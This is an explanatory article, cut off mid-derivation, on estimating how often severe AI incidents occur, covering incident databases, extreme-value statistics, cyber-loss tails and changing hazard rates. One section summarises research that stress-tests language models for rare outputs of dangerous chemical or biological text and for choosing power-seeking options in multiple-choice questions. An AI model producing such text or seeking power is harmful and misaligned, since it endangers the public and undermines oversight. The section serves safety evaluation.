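# Estimating how often rare, severe AI incidents occur from short and changing records

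## What a return period is and what records of AI incidents exist

A return period is the average time between events at least as severe as a stated level. Engineers and insurers have long used return periods for floods, storms and earthquakes, and insurers and regulators now have reason to want them for artificial intelligence. An insurer that covers losses from AI must set a premium and hold enough capital to pay claims, and a regulator must decide which safeguards are worth their cost. Both could use, for example, an estimate of how often to expect an AI incident that costs $1 billion or more.

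An AI incident is, loosely, an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025, although they count estimating insurance risks among the established uses of incident data. A severe incident is one whose harm exceeds a stated threshold, such as a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

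### Hazard rate, return period and return level

The hazard rate is the expected number of severe incidents per year at a given moment. If the rate stays at 0.01 a year, the return period is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100 years. The return level is the severity that incidents exceed, on average, once in a given period. "A $1 billion incident has a return period of 100 years" and "the 100-year return level is $1 billion" mean the same thing.

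A "100-year event" has a chance of about 1% of occurring in any given year. If that chance stays the same and one year's outcome has no effect on the next, such events do not occur at regular intervals, and a century without one does not make the next more likely. The chance of going 100 years without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The chance of at least one is about 10% over ten years and 26% over thirty.

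Statisticians call a process stationary when its probabilities stay the same over time, and non-stationary when they change. Stationarity may be a fair approximation for a river with a stable climate and an unaltered channel. It is much harder to assume for AI, because the systems, the number of people who use them and the safeguards around them all change within a few years. Suppose the hazard rate for a billion-dollar incident is 0.01 per year this year and doubles every year. Over five years the expected number of incidents is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.31, and the chance of at least one is about 27%. With a constant rate it would be about 5%. The first year's rate would make the incident a "100-year event" in both cases. A non-stationary process still has a clear hazard rate at each moment, but no single return period describes the whole span.

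### A model in two parts

Most methods for estimating return periods start from the same simple two-part model, which describes when events happen and how bad each one is.

For the timing, the usual choice is a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at some average rate. If that rate is r events a year, the probability of exactly k events in t years is

P(k events) = e^(−rt) × (rt)^k / k!

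where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With a rate of 0.01 over 100 years, rt equals 1. The formula then gives a 37% chance of no event, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more.

The model also draws each event's severity from a probability distribution. If p(x) is the share of events whose harm is at least x, then the hazard rate for those events is r × p(x), and under stationarity their return period is 1 / (r × p(x)).

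This product explains why a count of all incidents is a poor guide to how often severe ones occur. Suppose there are 400 incidents a year. If one in 10,000 costs $1 billion or more, the return period for that level is 25 years. If the share is one in 100,000, the return period is 250 years. In either case, a record of 1,700 incidents would most likely contain no billion-dollar event. The count could also double because small frauds became more common, while the rate of very large losses did not change. Tail models are used to estimate p(x) beyond the largest observed losses.

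The Poisson model also assumes that events are independent, which is harder to defend for AI incidents. Many AI systems share the same language models, training data, cloud infrastructure and data centres, according to a study by the insurer Allianz Commercial reported by the technology news site IT-Online. One fault in a widely used model could cause losses at hundreds of firms in the same week. An analyst can keep the Poisson model by treating those losses as one event with one large severity, but must then group losses the same way throughout the data.

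### Why severity needs a unit and a level

The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which discusses how to define AI incidents, says that risk depends on how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. AI data are thinnest on severity. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that how to define and track "serious" incidents was actively discussed in 2024, but that no standard was agreed. Unless they share a definition of what counts as one incident and how severe it must be to count as serious, two people who estimate the frequency of serious AI incidents may be estimating different things.

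Entries in the AI Incident Database, the longest-running of the main public records, vary widely in severity. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists those added between May and July 2026. A name-reading system that skipped and misannounced graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona is one entry, and so is a deadly strike on a primary school in Iran in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. Among the frauds in the same batch, a voice-cloning scam cost a resident of Indore about $2,000, while a platform with purported AI features served scam networks linked to $75 million in proceeds. The second sum is more than 30,000 times the first but less than a tenth of $1 billion.

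A single entry can also represent many harms. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025. Using a language-model tool, they estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two entries about widespread patterns of chatbot use, one of which relied on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harms rose roughly 5,000- to 55,000-fold, mostly because of how sources described the problem.

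When the severity of an AI incident is measured in dollars, it must be clear whose loss is counted. According to IT-Online, Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective vehicle safety systems and shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could easily bring the insurance industry's total losses to around $100 million. A single billion-dollar incident would be ten times that total. But insured losses are only part of the economic damage, and insurers may record an AI loss under cyber, product liability or directors' liability without identifying the role of AI. Allianz believes the full amount is larger than the confirmed claims, which is plausible, although an insurer has a commercial interest in saying so.

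### The main records

The **AI Incident Database (AIID)** is a public archive of harms and near harms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. To decide whether AI is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. Editors record allegations that sources have made public, without judging whether each is true.

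Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether a report describes a new event or belongs to an existing entry. A later lawsuit or a second newspaper story about the same event does not create a new entry. However, the guide allows an entry for a whole campaign, such as a run of related scams, to exist beside separate entries for incidents within it, so a count of entries can include the same incident twice. Mengesha and colleagues report that only 123 named people supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions received by the time they wrote.

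The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) refers to eight years of collecting data, which puts the start of the work around 2018. The database also includes earlier events, which editors add as they find them, and published charts of the annual totals start in 2012. The entries for early years therefore depend on which events people later looked for.

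**The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM).** The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, distinguishes harm that has occurred from harm that could occur. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. A near miss that the AIID would record as an incident would normally be a hazard in AIM.

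The monitor collects news reports automatically. Event Registry, a commercial service, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and a further step merges similar groups. The monitor gathers articles for four days after an event. An article that appears later is likely to enter as a separate event, so an incident that leads to a long court case can generate several entries. The OECD introduced this method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying its older material to match. Its methodology gives no start date for coverage, but the monthly series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, begins in 2020.

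The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the reports in the AIID along five taxonomies (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). It does not collect incidents of its own, so the AIID's editors determine what counts as an incident and how far back coverage goes. The tracker adds severity ratings, which the raw entries lack. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, which rated each incident in ten categories of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to infrastructure. A later version has 13 categories. Mylius does not claim that a given rating means the same amount of harm in different categories, so nobody can use the ratings to combine deaths and financial losses into a single total.

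His spot checks suggested that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents may be one or two points away from what a human would give. This may be tolerable for a broad picture of the data, but it matters more for severe incidents, because they are few and a single point can move an entry into or out of the tracker's "severe or catastrophic" filter.

Legally required incident reports don't necessarily add to these public records. The EU AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, and California has a narrower requirement for developers of the most advanced models, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither regime requires the authorities to publish the reports. Public data are better for automated driving. The US road safety regulator has required specified companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and its data contain 537 incidents with injury or property damage for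 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of them property damage.

### Annual counts, and why they disagree

Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 362 for 2025, with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Allianz, as quoted by IT-Online, gives 179 incidents for 2023, 307 for 2024 and 453 for 2025, and credits the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker. TechRound, a business news site, reports that the publication Cybernews found 346 AIID cases for 2025.

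| Count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, from TechRound | not given | not given | 346 |
| AIID, from Stanford HAI | not given | 233 | 362 |
| MIT tracker, from IT-Online | 179 | 307 | 453 |

All three rows draw on the same database, so the most likely reason for the gap is that the parties took their counts on different dates. Stanford HAI warns that the AIID keeps updating its totals, including those for past years. Of the 148 entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, at least 35 concern events dated 2025, so one quarter of editing raised the 2025 total by roughly a tenth of Stanford's figure. A few such quarters would explain most or all of the difference between 362 and 453. None of the three parties explicitly gives this explanation, and small differences in how they assign dates may also contribute.

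There is no complete figure for 2026 yet, and the number of new entries can't replace one because it counts incidents by when they were added, not when they happened. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's February 2026 roundup, then 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. By 19 September 2026, the highest entry number on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was 1697. The newest entries in September included a police officer's misuse of a licence-plate reader that had made the news in 2022 and a knife attack in Zürich from 2024. Atherton cautions against treating clusters of new entries as measures of how often harms occur.

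The OECD's figures are an order of magnitude larger than the AIID's. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, more than Stanford counted in the AIID for all of 2025. In mid-September 2026 the OECD site showed a total of about 17,048 incidents and hazards. Broader coverage and more duplicates contribute to the difference. Both databases show a steep rise in reports, but this may reflect more press attention, more use of AI or more harm per use, and separating these requires other evidence.

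### Four positions

Estimates therefore have to rely on about a decade of entries, with uncertain severities and yearly totals that change after the year has ended. One approach is to fit a curve to the largest recorded losses and estimate from it how often larger ones should occur. Analysts who doubt that one curve fits both past and future instead let the hazard rate vary with time, the amount of AI use or the safeguards in place. Others would combine the records with expert judgement using belief functions, which give a claim a lower and an upper degree of support rather than a single probability. Still others would give past frequencies little weight and rely on scenarios and causal models, which describe step by step how a severe incident could happen.

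## The case for extrapolating from the largest recorded losses

Analysts who extrapolate from the largest recorded losses rely on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a set of data. Flood defence is one of its best-known uses. In February 1953 a storm tide in the North Sea killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. Matsinos (2024), in *Extreme-value Statistics*, describes how the Dutch then built and reinforced dykes, dams and floodgates in line with the theory's predictions. Flood defences have to allow for storms worse than any on record, and an insurer estimating how often billion-dollar AI incidents will occur has a similar problem.

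Ranking past events can't give return periods much longer than the record itself. In a common formula given by Matsinos, the i-th smallest of n yearly values has an empirical return period of (n + 1) / (n + 1 − i) years. The largest of ten yearly values therefore has a return period of 11 years, the longest the formula can give for a ten-year record. To estimate a 100-year loss from that record, an analyst has to assume something about the shape of the distribution beyond the data.

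The argument for extreme-value theory is that mathematicians have proved which curves are possible in the far tail, so an analyst can fit one of them to the largest losses without knowing the rest of the distribution. The analyst could instead fit a standard curve, such as a lognormal distribution, to all the losses and use its upper end to estimate the very large ones. But small losses far outnumber large ones and largely determine such a fit, and curves that agree on ordinary losses can differ by a factor of thousands on very large ones.

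### The limit theorems

The central limit theorem explains why averages of many independent values tend to follow a normal distribution, whatever distribution the individual values have, provided its variance is finite. A similar result holds for maxima. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified the possible limiting distributions in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943.

Let M_n be the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. M_n tends to grow with n, so the theorem concerns a rescaled version, (M_n − b_n) / a_n, where a_n is a positive number and both constants depend on n. Suppose some choice of these constants makes the distribution of the rescaled maximum settle down as n grows, without collapsing to a single point. Then the limit must have the form

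G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

wherever the term in square brackets is positive. This is the generalized extreme value distribution. The parameter μ sets its location, σ its spread and ξ, the shape parameter, how heavy its upper tail is. Analysts use it for block maxima, such as the largest loss in each year.

If ξ is negative, losses have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)), the Gumbel distribution, and the frequency of large losses falls exponentially with their size. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and eventually follows a power law, so each doubling of the loss divides its frequency by 2^(1/ξ), which is 4 when ξ is 0.5 and 2 when ξ is 1. The variance is infinite once ξ reaches 0.5, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.

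*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) gives the ranges that insurers commonly assume. In terms of ξ, these are 0.25 to 0.5 for financial risks, 0.5 to about 0.83 for windstorms, floods and pandemics, and about 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes.

Block maxima waste data. Ten years of losses yield only ten yearly maxima, and the analyst discards the second-largest loss of a bad year even if it exceeds the largest loss of every other year. August Balkema and Laurens de Haan in 1974, and James Pickands in 1975, published a theorem that makes use of every loss above a high threshold u. If the distribution of losses satisfies the condition for block maxima, then as u rises, the distribution of the excess y (the loss minus u) approaches the generalized Pareto distribution:

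P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape parameter is the same ξ as for block maxima. The scale σ is different and depends on the threshold.

Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, stress threshold stability. If the excesses over a threshold u follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape ξ and scale σ, the excesses over any higher threshold u* also follow one, with the same shape ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(u* − u). This justifies estimating ξ from losses of tens of millions of dollars, which are fairly common, and applying it to losses of billions.

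### What the theorems require

The requirement that a limit exists excludes little in practice. Padoan and Rizzelli note that most standard statistical models with a density satisfy even a stricter version of it. Approximation error is a more practical difficulty. The theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises towards the largest possible loss, so at any threshold an analyst can use, the generalized Pareto distribution is an approximation whose error depends on the unknown distribution of losses. Padoan and Rizzelli criticise analyses that treat this approximation as exact and so wrongly conclude that the estimates have no bias in large samples.

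All the values must also come from the same distribution. *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains* (Michelucci and Venturini, 2025) gives the example of rainfall, where winter and summer measurements have different distributions and can't simply be pooled. AI incidents from 2016 and 2026 present the same problem. Analysts can keep the theory by letting λ, σ or ξ change with time.

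The basic theorems also assume that observations are independent. Matsinos cites a textbook example in which daily peaks of air pollution are correlated because the causes of pollution last for many days. Large losses from AI could cluster too, because many firms rely on the same models.

Even when large values cluster, yearly maxima approach a generalized extreme value distribution with the same ξ as independent values would, provided the process is stationary and dependence between extreme values fades as the time between them grows. Statisticians measure the clustering with the extremal index, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. The average cluster contains about 1/θ large values, and the maximum of n values behaves like the maximum of θn independent ones.

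Clustering reduces how much an analyst can learn from the data. Forty large losses in clusters of four are ten separate episodes. An analyst who treats them as 40 independent losses will report a standard error for ξ that could be half as large as it should be, and will expect four episodes a year when about one occurs. The usual remedy is to group losses that occur close together and keep the largest in each group. This makes sense for water levels, because a dyke that holds at the peak of a storm also holds before and after it. But financial losses add up, so an insurer would generally want the total for each group.

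### The threshold method, step by step

1. Choose the threshold u. If it is too low, ordinary losses enter the fit and bias ξ. If it is too high, too few losses remain. Michelucci and Venturini describe a common approach, the parameter stability plot: fit the distribution at a series of thresholds, plot the estimates of ξ, find the range in which they stay roughly constant and take the lowest threshold in it.

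2. Estimate the exceedance rate λ. This is the number of losses above u divided by the length of the record in years. The usual assumption is that they arrive as a Poisson process.

3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses by maximum likelihood. This means finding the σ and ξ under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. For n excesses y_1 to y_n, they are the values that maximise −n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × Σ ln(1 + ξy_i/σ).

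4. Check the fit. Plot the observed losses against the ones that the fitted distribution predicts for the same ranks. If the tail is heavy, also plot the share of losses above x against x with both axes on a logarithmic scale: far enough out, the points should fall near a straight line with a slope of −1/ξ. The yearly counts should vary about as much as a Poisson process would make them vary.

5. Compute the return level or return period.

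The last step combines the rate with the tail. The expected number of losses per year above a level x is

λ × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

and the return period of x is 1 divided by this number. To find the level with a return period of T years, set the expression equal to 1/T and solve for x:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

If ξ is zero, the formula becomes u + σ ln(λT). In both cases λT must be greater than 1, because the fit describes only losses above the threshold.

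### A worked example

Suppose a record contains 40 losses above $10 million in 10 years, an exceedance rate of 4 a year, and the fit gives σ = $15 million and ξ = 0.8. Under this fit, the median loss above the threshold is about $24 million, but the mean is $85 million because a few losses are much larger. The ten-year return level is about $350 million, so the largest loss in the record would probably be roughly that size.

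For the 100-year loss, λT is 400, and 400^0.8 is about 120.7. The formula gives 10 + (15/0.8) × 119.7, or about $2.3 billion, more than six times the ten-year level. For a loss of $1 billion, the term in square brackets is 1 + 0.8 × 990/15 = 53.8. Raising it to the power −1.25 and multiplying by 4 gives 0.0275 losses a year, or one about every 36 years.

A higher threshold would not change these answers if the fitted curve were exactly right. With a threshold of $50 million, the expected number of losses in ten years falls from 40 to about 10 and the scale rises to 15 + 0.8 × 40 = $47 million, but the 100-year loss is still about $2.3 billion. With real data the estimates would differ, and a large difference would suggest that the first threshold was too low.

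Padoan and Rizzelli point out that a return level leaves out the randomness of future events, which remains even if the parameters are exactly right. In the example, a return period of 36 years for a billion-dollar loss means a 24% chance of at least one in the next ten years. The return level also doesn't show how far a loss could exceed it. Losses above the 100-year level in the example average about $11 billion, which matters to an insurer who has to hold capital against them.

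The uncertainty in ξ is a more serious problem. In large samples, the standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of exceedances. Here it is 1.8/√40, or 0.28, which gives a 95% interval for ξ from 0.24 to 1.36. The table shows the effect of moving ξ to each end of that interval while keeping σ at $15 million.

| ξ | Return period of a $1 billion loss | 100-year loss |
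|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | about 32,000 years | about $210 million |
| 0.80 | about 36 years | about $2.3 billion |
| 1.36 | about 7 years | about $38 billion |

These figures show how sensitive the answer is to ξ, but they are not a proper confidence interval because the estimates of σ and ξ are correlated. A smaller ξ with a larger σ, or the reverse, can fit the same excesses, and in this example the large-sample correlation is about −0.5. Refitting σ at each end of the range for ξ gives about $20 million at the low end and $10 million at the high end, and the return periods become roughly 11,000 and 9 years. A better interval would come from the profile likelihood. For each candidate return period, the analyst finds the best-fitting σ and ξ, then keeps the candidates that fit almost as well as the overall best. With 40 losses, this interval would still be very wide, and short records can also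 bias the estimates.

The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. Reducing it from 0.28 to 0.1 would require about 320 such losses, or 80 years of data at the same rate.

### Cyber losses

Public records of AI incidents rarely include the loss amounts needed for this kind of extrapolation. The closest large record is of cyber losses, which also come from software, often involve a deliberate attacker and can spread through shared systems.

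Dacorogna and colleagues analysed cybercrime complaints made from July 2015 to April 2019 to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural and suburban areas. Of these, 60,985 listed a positive loss. The median loss was €522, the mean €3,477 and the largest about €8.1 million. They checked the large amounts by hand, and the distribution of losses of €500 or more looked stable from month to month. It was less clear whether the frequency of large losses was stable. With only 46 monthly counts, one standard test pointed to stationarity and another was inconclusive.

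They estimated the tail from 2,994 losses above a threshold of about €10,000. Maximum likelihood gave ξ = 0.98, with a 95% range of 0.93 to 1.04. Their own algorithm, which fits the whole distribution and chooses the threshold automatically, gave 0.81, with a range of about 0.79 to 0.82. The ranges do not overlap. Each range reflects how much the estimate varies when the analyst leaves out part of the data, but not how much it varies with the choice of method.

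That choice has a large effect on return periods. With about 800 exceedances a year, the return-level formula gives a €100 million loss a return period of about 110 years under the algorithm's fit and about 18 years under the maximum likelihood fit. Dacorogna and colleagues prefer their algorithm because it follows the largest losses more closely, while the maximum likelihood curve fits better just above the threshold but overstates how heavy the tail is. But their model puts the loss that one complaint in 200 should exceed at only about half its value in the data.

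They also tried standard rules for choosing the threshold. As the threshold rose from roughly the top 2.6% of losses to the top 0.23%, the estimate of ξ fell from 0.87 to 0.62. A stability plot should show a range of thresholds over which the estimate stays roughly flat, and this drop is probably too large to be chance. One possible cause is that complainants tend to report round numbers, which Dacorogna and colleagues identify as an important difficulty with the largest losses.

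Other data suggest much heavier tails. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites work by Martin Eling and co-authors that found values of ξ between about 1.4 and 1.7 for cyber losses. At such values the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses never settles on a fixed value as more data arrive, and an insurer can't base a premium on expected losses unless the policy caps the payout. In the invented example, changing ξ from 0.8 to 1.5 would shorten the return period of a $1 billion loss from 36 years to about five. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives the same range but cautions that nobody can be certain a real data set comes from an infinite-mean distribution.

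The studies may disagree partly because their victims differ. The French complaints came from individuals and from businesses that were mostly small or medium-sized. One of the studies behind the higher values, by Eling and Jan Wirfs, used 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses, which cover failures of processes, people and systems. Large companies can lose far more in one incident than a household can, so the operational-loss data are probably closer to what an insurer of billion-dollar AI incidents needs, although the sample is smaller.

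The largest recorded losses may be wrong too. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, used a commercial database from the firm Advisen. It covers more than 132,000 cyber events, but only 3,792 had a recorded loss and the company details they needed. They warn that losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that some may never be paid in full. Their summary lists the largest losses in five business sectors as $5 billion, $4 billion, $2 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion.

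A few such entries can strongly influence ξ, so Peters and colleagues tried estimators that leave out a chosen number of the largest losses and correct for the omission. The estimates still varied with the number of losses left out and the number used in the fit, which suggests that a few unreliable entries were not the only problem. The premiums they calculated for an imaginary company with $1 billion in wealth also varied. Depending on the modelling choices, the same data could make cyber risk look affordable to insure or uninsurable.

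Still, all the fits with numerical estimates here put ξ above 0.5, with values from 0.62 to 1.7, which means that the variance of cyber losses is infinite. This rules out models with normal or exponential tails, which would make very large losses almost impossible. If AI losses resemble cyber losses, an insurer has good reason to expect that the worst loss of a decade could exceed all the others combined. The fits are much less informative about how often a loss of a given size will occur.

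### Where trials are plentiful

Extreme-value methods can do better when researchers can generate as much data as they need. A developer can send a language model thousands of test queries in a day, although the model may receive billions after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues used extreme-value theory to forecast what would happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

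A language model can give different answers to the same query, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to one it almost always refuses. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Each query therefore has a number even when no harmful answer has appeared in testing. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the case in which ξ is zero. The highest score should then rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

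For example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability p of 0.0045%, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 0.67%. Then −ln p has halved, from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about 8%, and the worst of 100,000 about 29%. A developer who saw only the first 1,000 queries might have thought the model was safe.

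In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, measured how likely several of its 2024 models were to produce a specific harmful text in response to each query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some forecasts missed by far more than tenfold.

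A comparison with a lognormal model supports fitting the tail separately. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries would exceed a set elicitation probability, an event too rare for the test to measure directly. The tail method was typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000 for a lognormal model fitted to all the scores. The lognormal model also underestimated the worst query more often, 72% of the time compared with 34% for the tail method.

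They then tested 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model would choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The tail method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal model. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended use.

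Ten data points are enough for a usable forecast partly because Jones and colleagues fix ξ at zero on theoretical grounds instead of estimating it. They then check the forecasts against thousands of further queries. Someone with data on 40 AI losses can do neither, because there is no comparable argument for a particular ξ and checking a forecast of the 100-year loss could take centuries.

Michelucci and Venturini apply the theory to the worst errors of prediction models. In one test, they used data on 442 people with diabetes. They repeatedly trained a simple model on 80% of the patients, used it to predict how far the disease had progressed in the other 20%, and recorded the largest error each time. The average error was 44.9 points on the scale of disease progression, while the largest error in each round was typically over 150. The fitted ξ was −0.32, which implies an upper limit of about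 185 points. Their 95% interval for ξ is narrow, from −0.33 to −0.32, but every round reused the same 442 patients, so it provides little evidence of how much the estimate would change with new patients.

Neither method gives an incident rate. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of an output per query or per batch of queries, assuming that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. They note that attackers may break this assumption by changing their queries in response to the model's answers. To get from that chance to incidents per year, an analyst would also need to know how many such queries users send each year and how often the output leads to harm, since dangerous instructions may reach someone who never uses them or who could have found them elsewhere. Estimating the return period of a billion-dollar incident would also require the distribution of losses when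 harm occurs. The prediction errors don't measure harm either. An error of 150 points in a patient's predicted disease progression harms nobody until a doctor or patient acts on it, and the harm then depends on the treatment they choose.

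## The case for modelling a hazard that changes

The number of queries users send to AI systems changes from year to year, and so does the chance that a query leads to harm. The basic threshold method accounts for neither change, because it applies the average rate over the whole record to every year, past and future.

This average may describe none of those years well. The invented record of 40 losses above $10 million in ten years averages four a year. If the rate had doubled every two years, it would have risen from about 0.45 a year to about 14. An insurer who priced next year's policies on four losses would expect less than a third of the current annual number.

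### Exposure and the rate per unit of exposure

The hazard rate is the product of two quantities that an analyst can study separately:

h(t) = E(t) × r(t)

E(t) is exposure, the amount of AI use per year that could produce an incident, and r(t) is the number of severe incidents per unit of exposure. Suppose companies run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, for 2 billion hours a year, and five severe incidents occur per trillion agent-hours. The hazard rate is then 0.01 a year. If the companies double the hours and nothing else changes, the hazard rate rises to 0.02 a year.

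Use, capability and safeguards all affect this product. Growth in use raises E(t). General-purpose chatbots came into mass use only at the end of 2022, so most years in a record that starts in 2012 contain almost no exposure to them. Capability can move r(t) in either direction. A better model makes fewer mistakes at a given task, but people may use it for work where a mistake does more harm, such as moving money or changing software. Fraudsters can also use the better model. Safeguards lower r(t), often in steps, as when a developer withdraws a faulty version on a particular day or adds a filter that works until attackers find a way round it.

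Crash data for automated driving show why miles driven need to be separated from the crash rate per mile. The yearly number of crashes in the US regulator's data rose by 90% between 2024 and 2025. The rate per mile stayed the same if the vehicles also drove 90% more miles, but fell by 37% if they drove three times as many.

Miles are a fairly natural unit of exposure for cars, but AI has no equivalent. An hour spent summarising documents carries less risk than an hour spent managing a payment system. Suppose the first kind of work causes one incident per billion hours and the second causes 100. If the second kind grows from 1% to 10% of all hours, the average rate rises from about 2 to about 11 per billion, although neither kind of work has become more dangerous. An analyst can avoid mistaking this shift in use for a change in danger by estimating exposure and incident rates separately for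 each kind of use, multiplying the two, and adding the results, but each group then contains fewer incidents.

### Letting the parameters change

In the threshold method, the changing hazard enters through covariates, which are measured quantities that help to explain why a parameter moves. A simple version for the exceedance rate λ and the scale σ is

ln λ(t) = ln E(t) + a + b × c(t)

ln σ(t) = d + f × c(t)

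where c(t) might be a score for capability or the share of systems with a particular safeguard. The logarithms keep λ and σ positive. Exposure has no coefficient to estimate, because the model assumes that twice as much use of the same kind produces twice as many losses. The analyst estimates a, b, d, f and ξ together by maximising

Σ ln λ(t_i) − ∫ λ(t) dt − Σ [ln σ(t_i) + (1 + 1/ξ) × ln(1 + ξy_i/σ(t_i))]

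where t_i is the time of each loss and y_i its excess over the threshold. The first two terms describe when losses occur and the last describes their size. The hazard rate for losses above x is then the same product as before, with parameters that depend on time: λ(t) × [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ(t)]^(−1/ξ).

A change's effect on the return period depends on whether it alters λ or σ. More use of many unrelated systems should produce more losses, which raises λ. More use of a single shared model may instead make each loss larger, which raises σ, because one fault reaches more firms. In the invented record, where σ is $15 million and ξ is 0.8, doubling the number of losses would shorten the return period of a $1 billion loss from 36 years to 18, while doubling their size instead would shorten it to about 15.

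Analysts usually keep the shape parameter ξ constant, mainly because it is hard to estimate. With 40 losses, its standard error was 0.28. Splitting the record into two halves of 20 losses gives a standard error of about 0.4 for each half and 0.57 for the difference between them. The two estimates would have to differ by more than about 1.1 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a change that large could turn a moderately heavy tail into one with an infinite mean.

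Even long weather records provide little information about ξ. In *Design Life Level*, Rootzén and Katz (2013) fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the largest daily winter rainfall in Manjimup, Western Australia, from 1930 to 2004. They tried linear trends in all three parameters and kept only the trend in the location, a fall of 0.17 millimetres a year (standard error 0.05). They estimated a constant ξ of 0.15 (standard error 0.09), so 75 years of data barely distinguished it from zero.

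A constant ξ is still a strong assumption, because it means that the trend in moderately large losses also determines the trend in very large ones. River data give some reason for caution. *Assessment and significance of the frequency domain for trends* (2021), published by the US Geological Survey, reports tests for trends in small, median and large yearly floods at 2,683 US sites. Trends were most common in the median flood, at 36% of sites, so some sites had a detectable trend in ordinary floods and none in large ones. Trends in rare events are harder to detect, which may explain part of the difference. New AI capabilities could also make possible a kind of loss that has no smaller version in the record, and no trend fitted to past losses would include it.

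### What happens to the return period

If the hazard is a constant 1% a year, the average wait for an event is 100 years, and the expected number of events also reaches one after 100 years. When the hazard changes over time, these two times differ.

Salas and Obeysekera (2014), in *Revisiting the Concepts of Return Period and Risk*, extended the average wait to a changing hazard. Under stationarity, the year of the first event follows a geometric distribution, in which every year has the same chance p. They let the chance vary, so the probability that the first event comes in year k is

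(1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_(k−1)) × p_k

and the return period is the average of k under these probabilities.

The same idea works in continuous time. Suppose the hazard of a billion-dollar AI incident is 1% a year now and doubles every year, rising smoothly. Then h(t) = 0.01 × 2^t, and the expected number of incidents by time t is

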